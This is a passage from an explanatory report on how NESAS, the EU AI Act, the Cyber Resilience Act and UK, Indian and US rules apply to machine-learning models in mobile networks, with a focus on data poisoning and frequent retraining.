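GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), or NESAS, sets out the mobile industry's own scheme for producing this evidence. It combines an audit of how a vendor develops and maintains its products with laboratory tests of a particular product. The audit can reveal that a vendor has no routine for handling reported flaws, which no test of a finished base station would show, while the tests can find a flaw that got past a good routine.

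The two parts follow a fixed order:

1. The vendor describes its processes and signs a claim that they meet GSMA's requirements.
2. Independent auditors check the claim. Under GSMA's audit guidelines, they examine the company's written rules and also records that show whether staff follow them. They choose the samples without telling the vendor beforehand.
3. If the vendor fails a single requirement, the whole audit result is non-compliant.
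4. A vendor that passes can submit a product to an authorised laboratory, which it selects and hires itself. The laboratory has to be independent of the vendor.
5. The laboratory tests the product. It also checks evidence that the vendor used the audited processes to build it, since a good audit says little about a product that another team built in another way.

The tests come from security assurance specifications (SCASes), which 3GPP and other standards bodies write. According to GSMA's evaluation methodology, every product is tested against a generic SCAS, TS 33.117, and against the specific SCAS for each of its functions that has one. *NESAS Product Evaluations*, published by the test laboratory atsec, lists an Ericsson base station product that went through the generic tests and two specific sets, and a Huawei indoor radio product that went through only the generic tests. GSMA warns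 that the generic tests alone might miss threats specific to a product's function.

The SCASes assume an attacker of moderate ability, so a pass is weaker evidence that a product can withstand a well-resourced state group. NESAS doesn't guarantee that a product has no backdoor, and it doesn't cover the security of the whole network or of the connections between different vendors' equipment. It also doesn't set a pass mark for the final report, so the operator that receives the report decides whether the product is secure enough.

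NESAS does not issue certificates, but an organisation that runs a scheme based on it can. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, does this, and atsec lists a core network function from Mavenir under the BSI's scheme in April 2026.

### Whether NESAS reaches the model

GSMA's *FS.16* (2019; version 3.0, February 2025) sets out the audit requirements. The requirements for design through release don't mention models or training data. GSMA defines software as a "set of instructions, defined in a formal language", which covers a training script. But a model's weights are numbers that the script produces, so a vendor could argue that they are data and fall outside every requirement that refers to software.

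Several requirements are still broad enough to cover part of the work on a model, if the auditor reads them that way:

| Requirement | What it could cover | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis during design | Poisoning and evasion, because the analysis must include the product's effect on the network | Either attack, if the vendor's chosen method overlooks it |
| Review of new and changed source code | The code that trains and runs the model | The weights and the training data |
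| Version control for all data used in the build | Training data, if training counts as part of the build | Training data, if the vendor treats the finished model as the starting point |
| Tests with unexpected input | Malformed load reports | False load reports in the correct format |
| A unique identifier for each software release | A model delivered inside the release | A model that changes after delivery |
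| Security fixes separate from unrelated functional changes | A correction to the code around the model | Retraining, which can change security and function together |

The row on version control matters most for poisoning. If the auditor accepts training as part of the build, the vendor has to show where each dataset came from in its own system and who changed it. An operator can make this clear by stating in the contract that "build" includes training, and by asking for the part of the audit report that covers training.

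The auditor also expects a build to be reproducible and deterministic. Training usually isn't, so a vendor could fix the random starting values or agree with the auditor on how far two models may differ in test results.

The product tests have a similar gap. The evaluation methodology doesn't mention machine learning, so a laboratory has to test a model's decisions only if the SCAS requires it. The laboratory also has to do basic vulnerability testing, but an ordinary scan wouldn't reveal that a detector ignores a certain pattern of traffic.

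The documents are least clear about retraining. GSMA's framework says that a new product release "will trigger" the need for an up-to-date evaluation, but the evaluation methodology says only that an update "may trigger" one. The framework says that other NESAS documents prevail if they conflict with it, so the weaker wording probably applies.

Neither wording helps much if the operator does the retraining. A release is a version made available for deployment, and a model that learns inside the operator's network is never released in that sense. NESAS also leaves running the network to the operator. The evaluation report would still list the correct release, even though the model had changed many times since the tests.

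### The NWDAF and open RAN

The NWDAF has its own SCAS, 3GPP's TS 33.521. A laboratory evaluating an NWDAF under NESAS would use this specification with the generic tests. Each test needs starting conditions, steps and an expected result, so a laboratory can test a detector's accuracy only if the parties first agree on a set of recorded attacks and a minimum detection rate.

A general SCAS can't easily supply these, because 3GPP leaves model design to vendors and normal traffic differs between operators. The NWDAF with the poisoned detector would therefore probably pass every test of its interfaces. An operator can check what the laboratory tested, because the evaluation report has to list every test case, including any that were left out and why. If the laboratory didn't test the detector's decisions, the operator needs a separate test.

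For open RAN, the O-RAN ALLIANCE is building an assurance programme with GSMA that brings the alliance's own SCASes into NESAS. Its operator members named such a programme as a priority in an early 2025 poll. The alliance describes the programme both as established in 2025 and as due to be established in 2026. For a buyer, 2026 seems more accurate, since the alliance planned to publish the first SCASes that year.

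The alliance planned SCASs for the radio unit, the distributed unit, and the service management and orchestration system (SMO). The SMO includes the non-real-time RIC, where rApps run, so its SCAS could cover the platform that runs a switch-off rApp. The plan didn't include the near-real-time RIC, where xApps run. Even a SCAS for the platform wouldn't necessarily test an application from another company, let alone the model inside it.

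NESAS excludes connections between products, which matters more here than in a conventional network. In the attack by Gajjar and colleagues, a malicious application altered data that another application used. Two products could each pass their tests and still allow this attack when an operator runs them together with the wrong permissions. Someone has to test the combination, and only the operator is sure to have every product in it.

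The alliance also requires a signed list of components with every software delivery. This covers a model the vendor delivers, but retraining a model on the operator's own controller involves no delivery. The contract would have to require a new list for each retraining.

### A product that passes and then retrains every week

Suppose an operator buys an NWDAF with an attack detector. A laboratory tests the product in January, and the detector catches 95% of recorded attacks in one trial. The detector then retrains every week on the operator's traffic, so by July it has changed about 26 times. The January report is still good evidence about the interfaces if the code is the same, but it is weak evidence about what the detector now catches.

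One option is for the operator to freeze the model by turning off retraining, which keeps the evaluation valid for the model as well as the code. Freezing also stops an attacker from poisoning the model through new data, but the model becomes outdated. If attackers' methods changed enough to lower the detection rate by half a percentage point a week, it would fall from 95% to 84% in 22 weeks. Freezing therefore suits a model whose task changes slowly, such as one that estimates a battery's remaining life, but is a poor option for an attack detector.

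A second option is to test each new model as a new product, which is practical only when the model changes a few times a year. atsec's list has one release of an Ericsson baseband unit dated December 2023 and the next one listed dated May 2024, which gives some idea of the pace of ordinary evaluations. A detector retrained weekly would produce about 22 models in that time. If a laboratory needed ten working days to test each model, a newer one would be in use before the report arrived. A year's tests would take 520 working days, which is more than two full-time evaluators could complete, for a single detector.

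The third option is to assess the retraining process once and let it produce new models within agreed limits. The laboratory examines how the process selects data, which tests a new model must pass, and how the operator restores an earlier one. It also supplies poisoned data and records whether the release gate stops the resulting model.

This takes much more work at the start. To show with 95% confidence that the gate lets through fewer than 1 in 100 bad models, the laboratory would need to test it on 299 bad models and have it catch every one. Training that many small models, at ten minutes each, would take about 50 hours of computing, which is practical. Large models that take a day each would need most of a year on one machine. The result would cover only the kinds of poisoning that the laboratory tried.

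Even a good process leaves a risk that adds up over time. If an attacker poisoned the data every week and the gate missed 1 bad model in 100, the chance of at least one getting through in a year would be about 41%, assuming the weekly results were independent. The operator still needs limits outside the model and a way to detect a bad model in service.

For a weekly detector, the most practical arrangement combines the second and third options. The laboratory assesses the process, the operator runs an automatic set of tests on every new model, and the laboratory returns only when something outside the agreed limits changes. Those changes could include:

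- new training or inference code
- a new source of training data, or a large shift in the share from one source
- a different type of model
- a lower pass mark, or the removal of recordings from the test set
- a new power for the model, such as blocking devices when it could previously only raise an alarm

The automatic tests need protection from the vendor as well as from attackers. If the vendor has the test recordings, it can train the model on them, perhaps without meaning to. The laboratory could keep a hidden set of recordings, run it on the operator's system once a month, and report only the score.

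NESAS includes none of these options today, so the parties would have to agree on one themselves. When GSMA adds requirements, it allows a vendor whose processes haven't changed much to have an "interim audit" of only the new ones. A scheme could similarly retest only the behaviour of a model that retraining can affect.

### The EU's AI Act

NESAS is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is law, but its strictest technical duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the level of accuracy in the instructions.

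The article also requires the provider to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. EN 304 223 recommends, but doesn't require, that a threat analysis cover some of these attacks. The Act doesn't specify how many attacks a model must withstand, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about what is appropriate.

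For systems that keep learning in service, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later training. The switch-off model has such a feedback loop. If it wrongly switches off a cell, the cell records no traffic while it is off, and the model could learn from careless retraining on that data that the cell was not needed.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under certain other EU laws.

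The Act also addresses the retraining problem. A provider must reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as one if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the third option above. Writing only "the model improves over time" would specify very little, but a provider that recorded the data sources, tests and limits could retrain every week without a new assessment.

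### Whether a traffic-steering model is high-risk

Annex III covers AI systems that a provider intends as "safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. Under the 2024 text, the test for a model that steers phones between cells has three steps.

1. Is it an AI system? A model that learns from measurements and chooses a cell on its own almost certainly is. A fixed rule that an engineer wrote is not.
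2. Does it help to manage critical digital infrastructure? The Act's preamble refers to a list in another EU law, Directive 2022/2557, which includes providers of public electronic communications networks. A public mobile network therefore qualifies, while a factory's private network may not.
3. Is it a safety component? This step decides most cases.

The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Traffic steering arguably meets the second part of this definition, because a model that sends every phone to one overloaded cell could prevent somebody from calling an ambulance.

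The argument against treating a steering model as a safety component relies mainly on the preamble. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A steering model balances load and improves speeds, but it protects nobody directly, even if its failure could do harm. A broad reading of "endangers" would also cover nearly every model that can interrupt a phone call, which would make the word "safety" almost pointless.

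The second argument is stronger, so an ordinary traffic-steering model is probably not high-risk. This conclusion isn't certain, because a preamble helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles. The classification also depends on what the provider intends the software to do, so the same software could be high-risk if the vendor sold it as a way to keep emergency calls working during a disaster.

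| Model | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steers phones to balance load | No | It improves performance and has no safety function |
| Switches off quiet cells to save energy | No | The same, though a cell beside a hospital makes the case harder |
| Detects denial-of-service attacks | No | The preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity |
| Reserves capacity for emergency calls in an overload | Yes | Its purpose is to protect people |
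| Controls fire alarms in an operator's data centre | Yes | It closely matches an example in the preamble |

The Act exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare work for a person. A steering model that moves phones automatically would be unlikely to qualify. A system can also be high-risk under product law, and the 2024 text lists radio equipment among the products covered. But this second route requires both a safety function and a product that needs an outside assessment, so it would rarely cover a steering model that the Annex III route missed.

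Under this classification, Article 15's rules on poisoning probably don't apply to the attack detector, even though it is one of the models that an attacker has most reason to poison. An operator that wants those protections has to find them in another law or write them into the contract.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) fills part of this gap because it applies whether or not a product is high-risk. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. This can include a base station, a RIC and a separately sold xApp.

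Manufacturers have to assess cybersecurity risks, deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and deal with new vulnerabilities during a support period that is normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and send a first warning within 24 hours.

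The term "known exploitable vulnerability" covers only weaknesses that an attacker could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Without that limit, vendors could hardly sell a machine-learning model, because researchers can fool almost any model under some conditions. Atli's premises about base stations help in applying the test. A weakness that requires thousands of queries may not be exploitable through a phone, while one that a neighbouring xApp can use may well be. The vendor's threat model is therefore part of its legal evidence and should record what access each attack needs.

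A vendor must report an attack within 24 hours of learning about it, but it may not learn that a model is being slowly poisoned because the signs are in the operator's data. The contract should therefore require the operator to tell the vendor when it finds unexplained changes.

The five-person xApp company from the previous section would count as a manufacturer. Authorities can't fine micro and small enterprises like this one for missing the 24-hour deadline. Its other duties still apply, including five years of support, which may be longer than the company expects to sell the xApp.

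The EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't apply to a model that an operator builds only for its own network, because the operator doesn't place it on the market. The AI Act can apply, because it also covers systems that a company develops and puts into service for its own use. The operator's general security duties under the NIS 2 Directive apply to its network whether or not either act applies to the model.

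A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still need separate evidence.

### Which standards give a presumption of conformity

Under the AI Act, only a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity. An authority that disputes conformity then has to show why.

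EN 304 223 doesn't give this presumption for Article 15. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, to write the standards for the AI Act, while ETSI based EN 304 223 on the UK's code of practice. A vendor can still use it as evidence of good work, but has to explain how each provision meets the law's requirements. Not every European Standard supports a law, so the "EN" in its number can mislead readers about its legal status.

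The CEN-CENELEC drafts don't give a presumption of conformity either. They include drafts on risk management, quality management, robustness and cybersecurity for AI, and their lateness was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. A draft gains legal effect only after CEN-CENELEC has published it as a standard and the Commission has cited it. A vendor that designs a product to a draft should record which version it used, since requirements may change before then.

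The AI Act provides that a system certified under an EU-wide scheme based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but not its other requirements. A NESAS report doesn't create this presumption by itself, because neither GSMA's own scheme nor a national scheme such as the BSI's is an EU-wide scheme of this kind.

### The UK and India

UK telecom law covers network security regardless of the technology used. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires providers to identify and reduce the risk of a "security compromise", which includes anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network. A poisoned traffic-steering model that overloads cells would qualify, whether or not the model counted as a safety component.

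Regulations from 2022 set out the more specific duties, such as those on supply chains, monitoring and testing. A code of practice published the same year explains how large and medium-sized operators can meet them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a provider up to 10% of its turnover for breaking the law.

Failing to follow the code isn't an offence in itself, but Ofcom can ask an operator to explain why it didn't, and courts must take the code into account where relevant. Under the code, operators should give stronger protection to the functions that oversee and control the rest of the network. A management system that trains models and sends them to base stations could well be one of these. This code is separate from the UK's voluntary AI code.

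India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body of the Department of Telecommunications, wrote a standard for assessing and rating the robustness of AI systems in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. The rating covers whether a model keeps working when its input changes, which a SCAS tends to leave out. The standard is voluntary and separate from India's mandatory security tests for telecom equipment.

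Like any other test result, a rating may no longer hold after the model is retrained. A buyer should ask when the assessor tested the model, which version they tested, and what changes to the input they tried.

### The FCC's advisory council

In the United States, the most specific official work on AI in telecom networks is advisory. In June 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked its ninth Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), a group of outside experts, to recommend how AI could improve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of networks (Weber and Friedman, *FCC launches latest iteration of security advisory group*, 2024).

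The council's first AI report concerned the threats that AI systems pose to networks and ways to overcome them. It had been due in March, but the FCC (2025) put it on the agenda for 12 June 2025. Communications Daily's *AI Emerging as a Top Priority for FCC and Broader Trump Administration* (2025) quotes the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, describing the report as about how attackers can use AI to exploit weaknesses in communications networks.

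*FCC security advisory group recommends best practices for integrating AI* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the council warned that AI can add "new attack surfaces" to a network and called for protection of training data, models and their parameters. The council reviews uses of AI in telecom to find where best practices could apply. Attacks on an operator's own AI need different controls from attacks carried out with AI. An operator can defend itself against attackers who use AI even if it runs no models of its own, while poisoning matters only to an operator that runs them.

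The FCC (2026) listed two further relevant reports for its last meeting, on 24 March 2026. One recommends best practices for AI systems intended specifically for public safety networks, and the other covers security and reliability risks in 6G. Judging by its title, the first report does not cover a model that steers ordinary subscribers' phones, even though the same cells carry emergency calls.

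These reports do not bind operators. CSRIC works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and its members vote on advice to the FCC. To turn a recommendation into a duty, the FCC would have to adopt a rule within its legal powers, normally after a public consultation. Ignoring the advice on protecting training data therefore breaks no rule. After an attack, though, a regulator, customer or insurer could still ask why the operator had not followed advice that had been public since June 2025.
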